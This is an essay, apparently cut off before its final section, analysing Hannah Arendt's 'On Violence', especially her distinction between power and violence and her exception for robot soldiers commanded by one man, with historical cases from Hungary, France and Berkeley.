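# Hannah Arendt on power, violence and robot soldiers

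## How Arendt separates power from violence

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political philosopher who fled Germany in 1933 and reached New York in 1941. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she owes her reputation mainly to *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), a study of Nazi and Stalinist rule, *The Human Condition* (1958), a philosophical account of labour, work and political action, and *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1970) argued that power and violence are different things, not different amounts of the same thing. In her view, power belongs to people who act together, violence depends on tools, and every government so far has needed power in order to use violence. She allowed one possible exception, an army of robot soldiers commanded by a single man.

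### The quarrel behind the essay

In *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, the philosopher Richard Bernstein (2011) traces the essay to a heated panel at the Theatre for Ideas, a meeting place for New York intellectuals. The debate, held in December 1967 and recorded in *The Legitimacy of Violence as a Political Act?* (Chomsky, Arendt and Sontag, 1967), was about when, if ever, violent action could be legitimate. Arendt sat on the panel with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien, and the critic Susan Sontag spoke from the audience.

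*Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), a first version of the essay, followed in the New York Review of Books and opened with the nuclear stalemate. Arendt wrote that weapons had become too destructive for any political goal to match them or justify their use in war. The superpowers were arming to deter each other, and neither could sensibly aim at victory any longer. Meanwhile, the United States, which people called the greatest power on earth, could not end a war in Vietnam, one of the smallest countries.

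Arendt admired the courage of the 1960s students and their appetite for action, and she connected their mood with being the first generation to grow up with the nuclear bomb. Many had first believed in nonviolence, in the civil rights movement and the resistance to the Vietnam War. By the end of the decade some were quoting Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of anticolonial revolt, and Jean-Paul Sartre's preface to Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*, which presented violence as the way colonised people make themselves into men. Arendt thought Sartre had departed from Marx's view here without noticing, since Marx had compared the violence of revolutions to labour pains, which come before a birth but do not cause it. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, her main objection to the students' rhetoric was to the belief that violence could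 create power.

Arendt also made some ugly claims in this part of the book. She asserted that most Black students had entered American universities without academic qualifications and that their interest was in lowering standards. Bernstein, who defends the essay's central distinction, calls some of these comments "shockingly offensive" and thinks they explain why so many readers dismissed the rest. Her definitions do not depend on these comments, although several of her campus examples come from the same dispute.

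### Command and consent

Arendt found that theorists of the left and the right agreed that violence is "the most flagrant manifestation of power". She quoted the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who held that all politics is a struggle for power and that "the ultimate kind of power is violence". She thought Mills echoed Max Weber, who had defined the state as the rule of men over men by means of violence that is legitimate, or that passes for legitimate. Weber defined power itself as the chance to assert one's own will against the resistance of others. The French theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel, whose book *Power* she called the most interesting recent treatise on the subject, thought the essence of power was command, so that power exists wherever someone commands and others obey, and needs nothing else. Mao Zedong's dictum that power grows out of the barrel of a gun is consistent with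 these views, because if power means effective command, a gun is the most effective means of command.

Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves, a theorist of the state, asked how a policeman's order would differ from a gunman's if violence were the ultimate kind of power. He answered by defining power as force qualified by law. Arendt praises him for asking the question but rejects his answer because it makes power a milder grade of violence. Bernstein, in *Violence*, grants that anyone who takes power to mean rule over others, as Mills does, should accept that violence is its ultimate kind. Arendt therefore has to attack the premise that power means rule over others.

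Arendt begins by conceding that the idea of power as command has a long history. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes built it into the theory of the sovereign state. Greek writers classified governments by whether one man, a few or the many ruled. The Bible gave Europe a picture of law as commandment, and modern psychology added an instinct of domination. She has a good reply to the psychological claim. The wish to submit to a strong man is at least as common as the wish to be one, and ancient slavery makes no sense if giving orders is life's greatest pleasure. Slaveholders used their slaves to get free of household business so that they could spend time among equals, instead of staying at home to give orders.

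The other tradition she appeals to is just as old. Athenians called their constitution an isonomy, which Bernstein explains as the political equality that men had as citizens and not by birth. Romans called their form of government the *civitas*, the community of citizens. Neither term refers to a ruler. Eighteenth-century revolutionaries went back to these examples when they founded republics. They still talked of obedience, now to laws instead of men, but Arendt thinks they meant support. Citizens never support their laws as dependably as people obey a robber with a knife, who gets obedience at once and without discussion. But someone can break a law and still support it. A thief wants an exception for himself, but he still expects the government to protect his newly acquired property. In an appendix, Arendt compares laws to the rules of a game, which players accept because they want to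 play.

Arendt sums up her view of power with James Madison's line that "all governments rest on opinion". She applies it to monarchies as much as to democracies, and cites even Jouvenel, who remarked that a king, as one solitary individual, needs the general support of society more than any other government does. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power Runs Riot* explains that, on Arendt's account, a government that loses consent loses the basis of its existence, not only its reputation.

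### Five terms

Most people use "power", "strength", "force", "authority" and "violence" more or less interchangeably. Arendt thinks this is because they assume the only serious political question is who rules whom, which reduces all five words to names for ways of ruling. She gives each word its own meaning.

Arendt defines power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group rather than an individual and lasts only as long as the group keeps together. Somebody is "in power" when a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name. In a footnote, she gives the example of a successful student strike against campus authorities who were paying cafeteria and maintenance workers less than the legal minimum. A single student would have achieved nothing by staying away from class alone.

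Strength belongs to a single thing or person. Bernstein gives the example of Aeneas cutting down his enemies in Virgil's *Aeneid*. Even the strongest individual loses to enough people acting together, and Arendt adds that people often join together solely to bring such a person down.

Arendt would reserve "force" for the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "forces of nature" and "force of circumstances". This sense covers a flood but not a baton charge, which most English speakers would also call force.

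People recognize authority without being coerced or persuaded. It can belong to a person or to an office, which is why a Catholic priest can grant valid absolution while drunk. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, which is acting as a tyrant, or by arguing with him, which is acting as an equal. Laughter undermines authority more surely than anything else. To show how much daily life depends on authority, Arendt describes a New York subway train whose doors jammed. Transit officials asked the passengers to get off, but they refused, and the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people.

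Arendt describes violence as instrumental because it relies on implements, meaning weapons and other tools, to multiply the user's natural strength. A bank robber's gun, for example, multiplies an ordinary man's strength many times over. In the last stage of their development, she says, implements can replace natural strength altogether.

Bernstein admits that these distinctions look arbitrary at first, since they match neither ordinary speech nor the standard usage of political theorists. He defends them as part of a larger theory, in which politics consists of people who see the world differently meeting as equals and trying to persuade each other. Arendt defends them more briefly, saying that she took them from the real world but warning that they "hardly ever correspond to watertight compartments" there. Since nobody can refute a definition, the distinctions should be judged by whether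 they help an observer tell apart situations that the old vocabulary treats as the same.

### Numbers against implements

Arendt's most useful contrast is that power always needs numbers, while violence can do without them "up to a point" because it relies on implements. One machine gunner can hold hundreds of well-organised people at bay. She adds the qualification because even a tyrant who rules against everybody needs at least a few helpers to carry out the violence. She concludes, crediting Montesquieu, that tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government.

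Arendt describes the extreme form of power as All against One, and the extreme form of violence as One against All, which is impossible without instruments. Power in her sense can still be oppressive, because a majority without constitutional restraints can crush the rights of a minority and suffocate dissent without any violence.

Arendt also accepts that some people hold power over others. David Arndt, in a chapter on her political concepts, reads her as claiming that this depends on something more basic, a group's power to act. Slavery is the clearest example. Slaves outnumbered their masters, and Arendt argues that the masters stayed on top through their organised solidarity with one another rather than through better means of coercion as such. That solidarity was power in exactly her sense, though the slaves experienced it as domination. The example also shows that power in her sense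 does not depend on numbers alone.

Arendt applies the contrast to disrupted university lectures. A tiny unarmed minority shouts until a large lecture breaks down, even though the overwhelming majority of the class has voted for normal teaching. At one German university, a lone dissenter had apparently managed this against several hundred students. By Arendt's definitions, such episodes cannot have been victories of a violent few over the many, as people were describing them. The disrupters lacked the implements that One against All requires, and they did not have the numbers either, so something else must have stopped the lectures.

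Her explanation is that the majority could have stopped the disrupters but refused to. Several hundred students can overpower one heckler, but no one was willing to raise "more than a voting finger" for the lecture. Power requires people to act together on a preference, and these students did no more than vote for theirs. Arendt goes further and calls the onlookers, who were amused by the shouting match between student and professor, the latent ally of the minority. People also sit still out of boredom or fear, however. So the disrupters had more potential power than an opinion poll would have shown, because everyone who let them carry on in effect added to it.

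To show that the audience decides the outcome, Arendt imagines one or a few unarmed Jews in Germany before Hitler trying to disrupt an anti-Semitic professor's lecture. She leaves the reader to infer what would have happened. The comparison works because the minority is just as small and the shouting is the same, so the only difference is what the other people in the room are prepared to do about it.

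In 1969, students at Berkeley joined a fight to turn an empty university lot into a park, and 85 per cent of the nearly 15,000 who voted in a student referendum backed them. The authorities responded with police, National Guardsmen and gas. Arendt calls student power the strongest on any campus simply because students are the largest group there, and she thinks the Berkeley officials used violence to break that power.

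### Justification and legitimacy

Arendt writes that violence "can be justifiable, but it never will be legitimate", a distinction that depends on time. Violence is justified by a future end that it will serve. The justification is strongest when the end is close. Nobody objects to violence in self-defence, because the danger is present and the purpose immediate. The justification weakens as the end becomes more distant, since no one can reliably predict the results of action and the means may overwhelm the purpose. Violence therefore makes sense only for short-term goals, such as forcing a grievance into public view. William O'Brien, a nineteenth-century Irish agitator, called violence "the only way of ensuring a hearing for moderation". Arendt liked the saying and credited it to her fellow panellist Conor Cruise O'Brien, until he wrote to the New York Review to explain that he had been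 quoting William O'Brien.

For Arendt, power arises whenever people get together and act in concert, and its legitimacy comes from their first getting together rather than from anything the group does later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that first gathering as a pact of association, which people reaffirm each time they act in common. An example is the making and ratification of the American constitution, which Bernstein's account of her thought treats as the model of a founding.

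In Arendt's view, power needs no justification because people must already hold together as a group before they can pursue ends as a group. She compares power with peace, since wars are fought for peace or victory but the question of what peace is for has no answer. She then argues that whatever needs something else to justify it cannot be the essence of anything. Violence needs such justification, so it cannot be the essence of government. To conclude that power is the essence, she adds the premise that government is organised and institutionalised power.

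At the 1967 panel, Chomsky had distinguished justification from legitimacy in nearly the opposite way to Arendt. He said violence is illegitimate unless its consequences eliminate a still greater evil. Asked about the riots in American ghettos, he allowed that provocation might justify the rioters, but said legitimacy was a separate question because it involves the consequences for everyone concerned. He thus tied justification to the past and legitimacy to the future, whereas Arendt ties legitimacy to the past and justification to the future.

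Arendt's distinction between power and violence affects how she judges violent acts. Chomsky rejected the terror of the Vietnamese guerrillas because he did not believe it had produced their successes, and he said he would have accepted it had it been the only escape from lasting misery. Arendt condemned that terror without weighing its results. In her view, good results could at most excuse an act of violence, not give it the legitimacy that a community's power has from its founding.

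### In what sense the two are opposites

Arendt sums up her second chapter by saying that power and violence are opposites: "where the one rules absolutely, the other is absent." "Opposites" describes how they act on each other, since they can still occur together. Ten pages earlier she wrote that nothing is more common than their combination and nothing rarer than either in its pure form. Every ordinary government has both, in the form of a body of support and a police force.

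Arendt argues that rulers turn to violence when they are losing power. She sees the Soviet tanks in Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a sign of Moscow's shrinking power. Violence can destroy the power of those it is used against. If Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England, she writes, the result would have been "massacre and submission". But violence cannot produce power. In reply to Mao's claim that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, she says that a gun secures instant and perfect obedience, and "what never can grow out of it is power". If violence destroys all power and then stays in control, the result is the form of government she calls terror. She considers the phrase "nonviolent power" redundant.

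When power and violence occur together, Arendt holds that power is the primary factor and violence depends on it. She calls this the "ascendancy" of power over violence. This thesis goes beyond the conceptual claim that power and violence are different things. It adds a causal claim, that rule by violence alone cannot exist, or cannot last. Someone could accept all five of her definitions and still think that a ruler with no power, in her sense, might govern for decades with enough weapons. The definitions leave the causal claim open, so settling it takes evidence about how rulers actually get violence carried out.

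### The earlier account of power

Arendt had already set out much of this twelve years earlier in *The Human Condition*, where she wrote that power springs up between people when they act together and vanishes when they disperse. Nobody can stockpile power for an emergency the way a government can stockpile weapons. Patchen Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, notes that in Arendt's wording power vanishes when people disperse, not when they stop acting, so a group that stays together keeps its power between actions. Arendt says "organization" is the modern name for what keeps people together in the meantime.

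Arendt's account changed in two ways between the books. In 1958 she used "force" for what one man can exert against his fellows, which is close to what she later called violence. She also described power as independent "to an astonishing degree" of numbers, since a small, well-organised group can rule a populous empire almost indefinitely. By 1970 she held that power always needs numbers. The examples of the slaveholders and the lecture hall suggest that she had changed the emphasis more than the doctrine, because in both the outcome depends on how many people will act together, and a small group that does so can prevail over a much larger one that doesn't.

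In the earlier book, Arendt also rejects the popular idea of the strong man who is powerful because he stands alone. Such a ruler gives orders, other people carry them out, and he claims their work as his own. Arendt calls the belief in such a man a superstition. She says history is full of strong and superior men who failed because they did not know how to enlist the help of others. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need other people's help to carry out his orders.

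## The robot-soldier passage and its source

Arendt mentions robot soldiers twice in *On Violence*, forty pages apart. The first mention, on page 10, comes in a list of changes in warfare. A few weapons could wipe out every other source of a nation's power in moments. Biological weapons would let small groups upset the strategic balance, and would be affordable for countries that could not build a nuclear bomb. Robot soldiers would, "within a very few years", make human soldiers "completely obsolete". Lastly, poor countries had become less vulnerable than great powers in conventional war, and technical superiority could be a liability against guerrillas. Arendt gives the robots a single clause and does not mention who would command them.

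Robot soldiers matter much more on page 50, where Arendt writes that no government has ever relied on violence alone and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers, she says, could change this ascendancy of power over violence. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and, conceivably, let "one man with a push button" destroy whomever he pleased. She gives the idea one sentence and then turns to slavery.

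Arendt connects the two mentions with the phrase "as previously mentioned", but on page 10 only the soldiers disappear. An army without soldiers could still have mechanics, programmers and a general staff, and any of them might refuse to cooperate. The complete removal of people and the single man in command first appear on page 50, where the setting also changes from war between states to a ruler and his subjects.

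### The argument in steps

Arendt never lays the argument out in order, but its parts all appear between pages 41 and 50:

1. Violence works through implements.
2. People have to use those implements, because one man cannot fire every gun or guard every street himself.
3. Whether these people obey depends on opinion, and on how many of them share it.
4. Therefore even a tyrant needs helpers who support him, and their support is power in Arendt's sense.

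The third step is the least obvious, since a ruler could presumably frighten his soldiers into obeying. But somebody would have to frighten them, and that person would need some other reason to obey. Arendt leaves this reply to the reader and writes only that the relation of command and obedience does not itself determine whether people obey. A government's weapons become useless to it once the army and police will not use them.

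Robot soldiers remove the second step. The first step still holds because the robots are themselves implements. The third is still true of people, but it no longer matters to the ruler, who has nobody left to persuade. Without the second step, the conclusion no longer follows, and a tyrant might rule without helpers.

The robot-soldier exception affects Arendt's causal claim that rule by violence alone cannot exist or last. It does not affect her conceptual distinction between power and violence, because the push-button ruler would have enormous means of violence but, in her sense, no power.

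By naming an invention that could change the precedence of power over violence, Arendt also treats that precedence as a claim about how violence has worked so far. Without this exception, readers might complain that she had made it true by definition, in which case no invention could change it.

### The wording of the exception

The word "only" in Arendt's sentence means that no bomb, gas or tank, however destructive, could do what robot soldiers might do, because somebody would still have to use it. Arendt does not defend the word separately, and it may be too strong. A drug that left human soldiers unable to refuse an order would have much the same effect.

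Read strictly, the word "completely" limits Arendt's exception to a ruler who needs no human helpers. A ruler whose robots depend on five hundred loyal technicians is still the tyrant she describes on page 41, who needs helpers even though "their number may be rather restricted". She gives no number below which helpers stop counting.

Arendt writes that robot soldiers *would* eliminate the human factor and would *conceivably* put one man in charge, so she is less sure of the second result than of the first. Her caution is justified, because removing the soldiers does not decide who controls the machines. A general staff or a ruling party could share the controls among dozens of people. This very small group would still depend on power in Arendt's sense, because its members would have to act together.

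"Whomever he pleased" means that the ruler can choose his victims. But Arendt writes that he could "destroy" them, and does not add that he could make people work, pay taxes or believe him.

Arendt thought violence could destroy the power of an unarmed crowd, which faces "men's artifacts" instead of men, and that these artifacts grow more destructive as the distance between opponents increases. The Soviet tanks in Prague could defeat the power of the Czechoslovak people, but they still needed crews from an army that obeyed Moscow. A robot army would replace that support, which is the power behind the violence.

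### The 1969 and 1970 texts

The exception was already in the version Arendt published in the New York Review of Books on 27 February 1969. She changed the sentence little for the book, but she changed several passages that bear on it.

| Passage | 1969 magazine text | 1970 book |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the new weapons on power and violence | "a reversal" | "a complete reversal" |
| What soldiers and police must be prepared to do | "risk their lives and use their weapons" | "use their weapons" |
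| The ruler's victims | "whomever he pleases" | "whomever he pleased" |
| What single men without supporters lack the power to do | "use violence" | "use violence successfully" |
| The tyrant's need for helpers | Not at the matching place | Page 41 |
| All against One, One against All | Not at the matching place | Page 42 |

The second row matters most for robots. Soldiers may refuse an order because they could die carrying it out, or because they will not shoot the people in front of them. Armour and remote control address only the first reason. By dropping "risk their lives", Arendt made the government's position depend on soldiers' willingness to fire, which a weapon that only keeps its operator safe does not provide. She may only have been shortening a long sentence. In any case, robot soldiers would remove both reasons for refusal.

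Adding "successfully" corrected a plain mistake, because a lone assassin can use violence without supporters. According to the revised wording, he cannot achieve much by it, but Arendt does not explain what would count as success.

The additions on pages 41 and 42 and the book's new remark that implements can finally replace human strength support the exception better. They make robot soldiers look like the point at which One against All could happen, whereas in 1969 the robot soldiers had looked more like an aside.

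### Thring's forecast

In a footnote on page 10, Arendt credits the robot soldiers to *Robots on the March*, a chapter by the British engineer Meredith Thring in *Unless Peace Comes* (1968), an essay collection edited by the science writer Nigel Calder. She took the other quotations in her list from the same book, along with the "apocalyptic" chess game between the superpowers on her opening page. According to Kirkus Reviews (1968), the book contains fourteen essays in which sixteen scientists from six countries speculate about the wars of the 1980s. Rider University's library catalogue lists Thring's chapter under "Self-controlling weapons", between germ warfare and a chapter called *How to Wreck the Environment*.

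Queen Mary University of London's *Robotics60* describes Thring as one of the first professors of robotics at a British university. According to The Independent's obituary, *Professor M. W. Thring*, he had worked on robot firefighters and domestic robots and was "a staunch pacifist". The machines in his laboratory were modest. That Eric Alper's blog post *Watch British Pathé's 1968 Robots Predict the Future* describes a newsreel from the year of the forecast, in which his team showed a model centipede, a metal-legged machine that walked across a table, and a carriage that climbed a small stairway.

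Vivek Thangam, an engineer at the US Department of Energy who reviewed the collection more than half a century later, reports that Thring thought engineers would solve object recognition within a decade. Thring also imagined a "Walking Bomb", a heavily armed and armoured robot carrying a nuclear device. Its owners would send it towards an enemy city, and it would shoot at anyone who opposed it on the way and explode when it arrived. Thring considered how horrifying its slow approach would be, but he also saw an advantage in the slowness, because diplomats might reach an agreement in time to call the robot off.

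Thangam thinks Thring was far too optimistic about the pace of progress and partly blames the influence of science fiction. Some readers had doubts at the time. Higinbotham, who had run the instrumentation division at Brookhaven National Laboratory for twenty years, reviewed the collection in *Dialogue or Die* in January 1969, a month before Arendt's essay came out. He found the chapter on automatic warfare "unconvincing and weak".

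The dates were wrong, since engineers had not solved object recognition by 1978 and armies still recruit human soldiers. Others repeated the forecast, including the defence analyst John Pike, who expected armed robots within a decade and thought that condolence letters would become a lost art. In Opinio Juris' *John Pike on “Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield”* (2009), a law blogger disputed this. The blogger could not imagine robot snipers that soon and expected robots to start by taking over the many jobs that involve no shooting. Pike's decade ended in 2019 with human infantry still in service. But armed forces do now use weapons that recognise targets in camera images, so what Thring predicted was possible, though he expected it too early.

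Automation in Arendt's day was of a different kind. The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* recalls the "automated battlefield". Scientists in the Jason advisory group designed parts of it for use in Vietnam, where North Vietnam was moving men and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, from the same era, describes cheap pilotless aircraft, some with airframes that factories could stamp out of plastic like toys. It calls these aircraft "remotely manned", and they still needed an operator, though he was no longer on board.

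The idea of a robot soldier was also much older than Thring's chapter. Gizmodo's *When Wars Are Fought With Robot Soldiers (1935)* reproduces part of a Texas newspaper feature with drawings of robots that had machine guns for heads, and remarks that such predictions were common in the 1930s. Many people then hoped that robots would spare soldiers the slaughter of another world war. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is closer to Arendt. Michigan Tech's *Robots at War* (2022) recounts that workmen in the play revolt against the robots replacing them, and that people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments turn the robots into soldiers only afterwards, and a newspaper headline reports that they have killed over seven hundred thousand citizens in occupied territory.

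Arendt was therefore not the first to imagine robots attacking civilians. Kirkus Reviews had mentioned "the use of robot soldiers against civilian populations" among the subjects of Calder's collection, without specifying whether the civilians belonged to the enemy or to the robots' own country. Arendt seems to have added the connection to a ruler's need for support.

Arendt was less careful with the forecast than her own standards required. In pages she added for the book, just before the weapons list, she attacks the strategic experts of her time for letting a hypothesis turn into a "fact" after a few paragraphs. She writes there that predictions only project present processes forward, assuming that nobody acts and nothing unexpected happens. Three pages later she introduces Thring's prediction with the words "we know that".

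Thring's mistake about the 1970s weakens what Arendt says on page 10 much more than what she says on page 50. On page 10 she offers a prediction with a date that has now passed. Her claim on page 50 is about what robot soldiers could do if anyone developed them, so it doesn't depend on Thring's prediction.

### Why the nuclear button was not already the exception

In 1969, a push button would have made most readers think of nuclear war. Arendt puts the exception in the future, even though the American and Soviet leaders could each already order the deaths of millions, which seems to fit "one man with a push button". She does not discuss this difficulty, so any explanation is an interpretation of her text.

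One answer is that the button was a figure of speech. A president who ordered a launch needed officers to pass the order on and crews to fire the missiles. They were helpers in Arendt's sense, and they could have refused. On this reading, nuclear weapons were an extreme case of the old rule, with very few helpers and a great deal of violence.

This answer is incomplete, because it makes the exception depend on a detail of launch procedure. If engineers had connected the president's button directly to the missiles, he would have needed nobody else at the moment of firing. Thring's Walking Bomb would have had no crew either. It is hard to believe that Arendt would have thought a change of wiring could end the precedence of power over violence.

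The words "whomever he pleased" suggest a better answer, which is that a ruler could use robot soldiers against particular people. They could arrest or shoot one strike organiser without destroying the factory. A nuclear weapon kills everyone in a city, including the ruler's own supporters and officials, so he can threaten a foreign enemy with it but can hardly use it to break a strike in his own capital. Arendt quotes the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who called thermonuclear war "a means of universal suicide".

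Both conditions are necessary. A police marksman would not be enough because he can refuse to fire, nor would a fully automatic missile, which cannot pick one person out of a crowd. Arendt's robots would have to be able to choose their victims but unable to refuse orders. For that purpose, the important part of Thring's forecast was object recognition, since the Walking Bomb, despite its guns, was still a way of blowing up a city.

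### Whether Arendt's three statements agree

Two other statements in the book are hard to reconcile with the exception. On page 48 Arendt writes that better weapons make "hardly any difference" to the chances of a revolution. If so, it is unclear why robots should matter so much. On page 10 she writes that the new weapons already amount to a complete reversal in the relationship between power and violence, in which case robots cannot be the only thing that could upset it.

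The remark on page 48 is a reply to theorists who thought modern arsenals had made revolution nearly hopeless. Franz Borkenau, writing in 1937 about the defeat of the Spanish revolution, concluded that every revolution would now meet the most modern and ruthless machinery in existence. Chomsky quoted him with approval and thought the French and American interventions in Vietnam had proved him right. Arendt drew the opposite conclusion from Vietnam. She argued that governments had always had overwhelmingly better weapons than rebels, who began with beer bottles and Molotov cocktails, and that revolutions had succeeded anyway when soldiers stopped obeying.

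This fits the exception quite well. A government whose tank crews have gone home gains nothing from a better tank unless it needs no crew. The claim on page 48 holds as long as people operate the weapons, and page 50 describes what might follow when they no longer do.

Arendt dismisses technical improvements because the gap in firepower was always enormous, but she does not consider that they might also reduce the number of people a government needs. If one machine gunner can hold off hundreds, as she says herself, a ruler with machine guns has fewer soldiers to keep loyal than a ruler with muskets. His fate then depends on the opinions of a smaller and perhaps better-paid group. That could make a large difference to a revolution well before the number of soldiers reaches zero, and Arendt gives no reason to think that only reaching zero matters.

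She came close to admitting this in a footnote to the magazine text. The sociologist Nathan Glazer had compared the student radicals to the Luddites, who smashed machines in early nineteenth-century England. Arendt objected that much of the new machinery was for destruction, and that rebels could not smash it because they did not know where it was or how to smash it. If she was right, technical change had already made some difference to what rebels could achieve.

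The reversal on page 10 is harder to reconcile with the exception. The most natural reading is that Arendt had a different relationship in mind there. She explains in the next sentence that a country's stock of weapons may soon be no reliable sign of its strength and no protection against a much smaller country. This is about the security of states, whereas the exception concerns a government's hold over its own people. She also begins the following paragraph by contrasting international relations with domestic affairs.

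But Arendt soon joins the two subjects, in her reference back on page 50. On the next page she uses the war in Vietnam to illustrate the ascendancy of power over violence, so she evidently thought that it applied to wars as well. Also, not all the items on the page 10 list support a reversal. Nuclear and biological weapons might let a few people destroy a powerful nation, but the success of poor guerrillas against a rich army is an example of the old relationship, in which the better-organised side beats the better-armed one.

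In all of the items, though, counting weapons no longer shows which country will win. "Power" in that paragraph has to mean roughly what it means in "the great powers", because Arendt does not define the term herself until page 44. The three statements are then consistent, but only if Arendt used "power" and "violence" too loosely on page 10, as she complained political scientists did.

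## The view that violence depends on those who carry it out

The robot-soldier exception matters only if Arendt was right that a government's weapons are useless without soldiers and police willing to use them. She drew her evidence mainly from revolutions.

### How a well-armed government collapses

Arendt concedes that in a contest of violence against violence the government always has the upper hand. But once its forces stop obeying, she writes, it can no longer suppress even a small revolt, and "the arms themselves change hands". The rebels acquire rifles and tanks they could never have won in battle. By the time they can stage an armed uprising, she adds, they often no longer need one.

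Arendt thought the state usually fell apart before rebels had weapons, and that its collapse allowed them to arm themselves. Revolutionaries who planned by the textbook expected to collect weapons first, then fight the army and take over the state. Collapse did not guarantee a revolution, though. A government without support could last for years if nobody tested it, and when one did fall, some group had to be ready to take over.

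The soldiers' position suggests why the collapse is so sudden, which Arendt does not explain. A soldier who refuses an order alone will probably go to prison or be shot, but if his whole battalion refuses, nobody is left to punish him. Discontent can therefore build up for years without visible effect, until a few open refusals make the next ones safer. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a study that forecast coups and revolts, relies on a similar tipping-point argument about protesters and treats the military's behaviour as a key factor in whether a revolution succeeds.

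A mathematical argument also supports Arendt's view that the government's head start in weapons matters less than it seems. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle as two forces wearing each other down. If *x* and *y* are the sizes of the forces, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which one fighter on each side puts enemies out of action, then *x* shrinks at the rate *by* and *y* at the rate *ax*. The first force wins if *ax*² is greater than *by*² at the start, so initial numbers matter a great deal. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) adapts this model to a population divided between the government and the rebels. In this version, the winner depends on the fraction of the population behind each side and on how effectively each side fights, not on the initial sizes of the forces.

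This result supports Arendt's claim that popular support matters, but not her claim that technical improvements make hardly any difference. Fighting effectiveness also matters, so a government that is losing supporters could make up for it with deadlier weapons.

### Hungary in 1956

On the evening of 23 October 1956, a crowd gathered outside the radio building in Budapest to insist that the station broadcast the students' demands. The secret police guarding the building opened fire. The army sent reinforcements, but many of the soldiers would not shoot, and some handed their rifles to the crowd. People took more weapons from barracks, police stations and arms depots during the night. Colonel Pál Maléter, sent with tanks against the insurgents at the Kilián barracks, eventually joined them, and so did the Budapest police chief, Sándor Kopácsi.

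Arendt's statement that the weapons changed hands "within a few hours" is therefore accurate, though most Hungarian army units stayed out of the fighting rather than joining the revolution. Their absence was enough to ruin the government, since the secret police could not hold the city alone.

The revolution lasted less than two weeks. Soviet troops who had entered Budapest on 24 October withdrew at the end of the month, and a much larger Soviet force attacked on 4 November. Some of the newly arrived soldiers reportedly thought they were in Berlin or at the Suez Canal. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled the country. János Kádár, whom Moscow installed, led Hungary until 1988.

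Hungary is Arendt's best example of how a government loses its weapons, but it also shows that a government can get them back, because the helpers a ruler needs don't have to come from the population he rules. The soldiers who restored communist rule did not share the opinions of people in Budapest, and most could not speak to them.

### De Gaulle's visit to Massu

In May 1968, student protests in Paris grew into a strike of several million workers. On 29 May President Charles de Gaulle left the capital without telling his prime minister where he was going, and flew to Baden-Baden to see General Jacques Massu, who commanded the French forces in West Germany. Arendt compares the trip to Canossa, where the emperor Henry IV did penance before the pope in 1077. Many officers had never forgiven de Gaulle for giving up Algeria, and generals including Raoul Salan had tried to seize power in 1961.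 In her view, de Gaulle needed the army's support but could not command it, so he made concessions to get it.

She lists the supposed concessions in an appendix. Salan received an amnesty. Georges Bidault, a former prime minister who had opposed Algerian independence, returned from exile, as did Colonel Lacheroy, sometimes called the "torturer in Algeria". Arendt suspected that de Gaulle's speech blaming the Communist party for the unrest was also part of the bargain. She admitted that little was known about the negotiations.

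Historians still disagree about why de Gaulle made the visit. Massu later wrote that de Gaulle thought everything was lost, and that he talked him into going back. Others think de Gaulle staged his disappearance to frighten the country, or wanted to be sure of the army in case he needed it. Salan did leave prison in June, as Arendt's explanation would predict. But de Gaulle also faced an election that month and wanted the votes of people who had sided with Salan, so the evidence for a deal with the generals is circumstantial.

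The episode is a weak test of Arendt's rule because nobody ordered the army to fire on the strikers. The police obeyed throughout. De Gaulle recovered by dissolving the National Assembly. Several hundred thousand supporters then marched in Paris, and his party won a large majority. This fits her broader idea that governments depend on support, but it gives little evidence of what soldiers would have done.

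The failed coup of 1961 would have been a better example for her. The generals controlled Algiers and had some of the best regiments in the French army. De Gaulle told the conscripts by radio not to obey. Many refused to follow their officers, and the coup collapsed within days.

### The Guardsman at Berkeley

Arendt took the story of the National Guardsman from Sheldon Wolin and John Schaar's report in The New York Review of Books. In May 1969, police with shotguns cleared protesters from the streets around the disputed park, wounding dozens and killing James Rector, who was twenty-five. Two thousand Guardsmen arrived soon after. On 20 May a helicopter sprayed gas over the campus. The next day one of the Guardsmen threw his rifle and helmet to the ground, reportedly shouting that he could not stand it any more. His superiors had him handcuffed and sent him to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed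 "suppressed aggressions".

Arendt tells this story to ridicule a theory of human behaviour that could explain a soldier's conscience only as an illness. She does not offer it as an example of a government losing its army. She also mentions that some Guardsmen fraternised with the students, and other reports support this. *Berkeley! (1)* (1969), a sympathetic account in the radical newspaper Fifth Estate, describes a Guardsman telling a young woman that he could not shoot any of the protesters.

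Their sympathy had little effect on the operation. The day after the Guardsman dropped his rifle, police and Guardsmen surrounded a peaceful march and arrested 482 people, including shoppers and a mailman. Governor Ronald Reagan refused the city council's request to withdraw the Guard. Barnes, in *An Outcry*, the Newsweek report that Arendt cites, wrote that the helicopter may have cleared the plaza for twenty minutes but turned hundreds of nonviolent students into radicals. That supports Arendt's view that a government loses support when it uses violence. But although Reagan lost support on the campus, he gained it among California's voters, who mattered more to him. Barnes thought the confrontation had helped him politically, and Truthdig's *The Battle for People's Park, Berkeley, 1969*, a review of Tom Dalzell's history of the conflict, describes it as a stepping stone to the White House.

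### How often troops refuse

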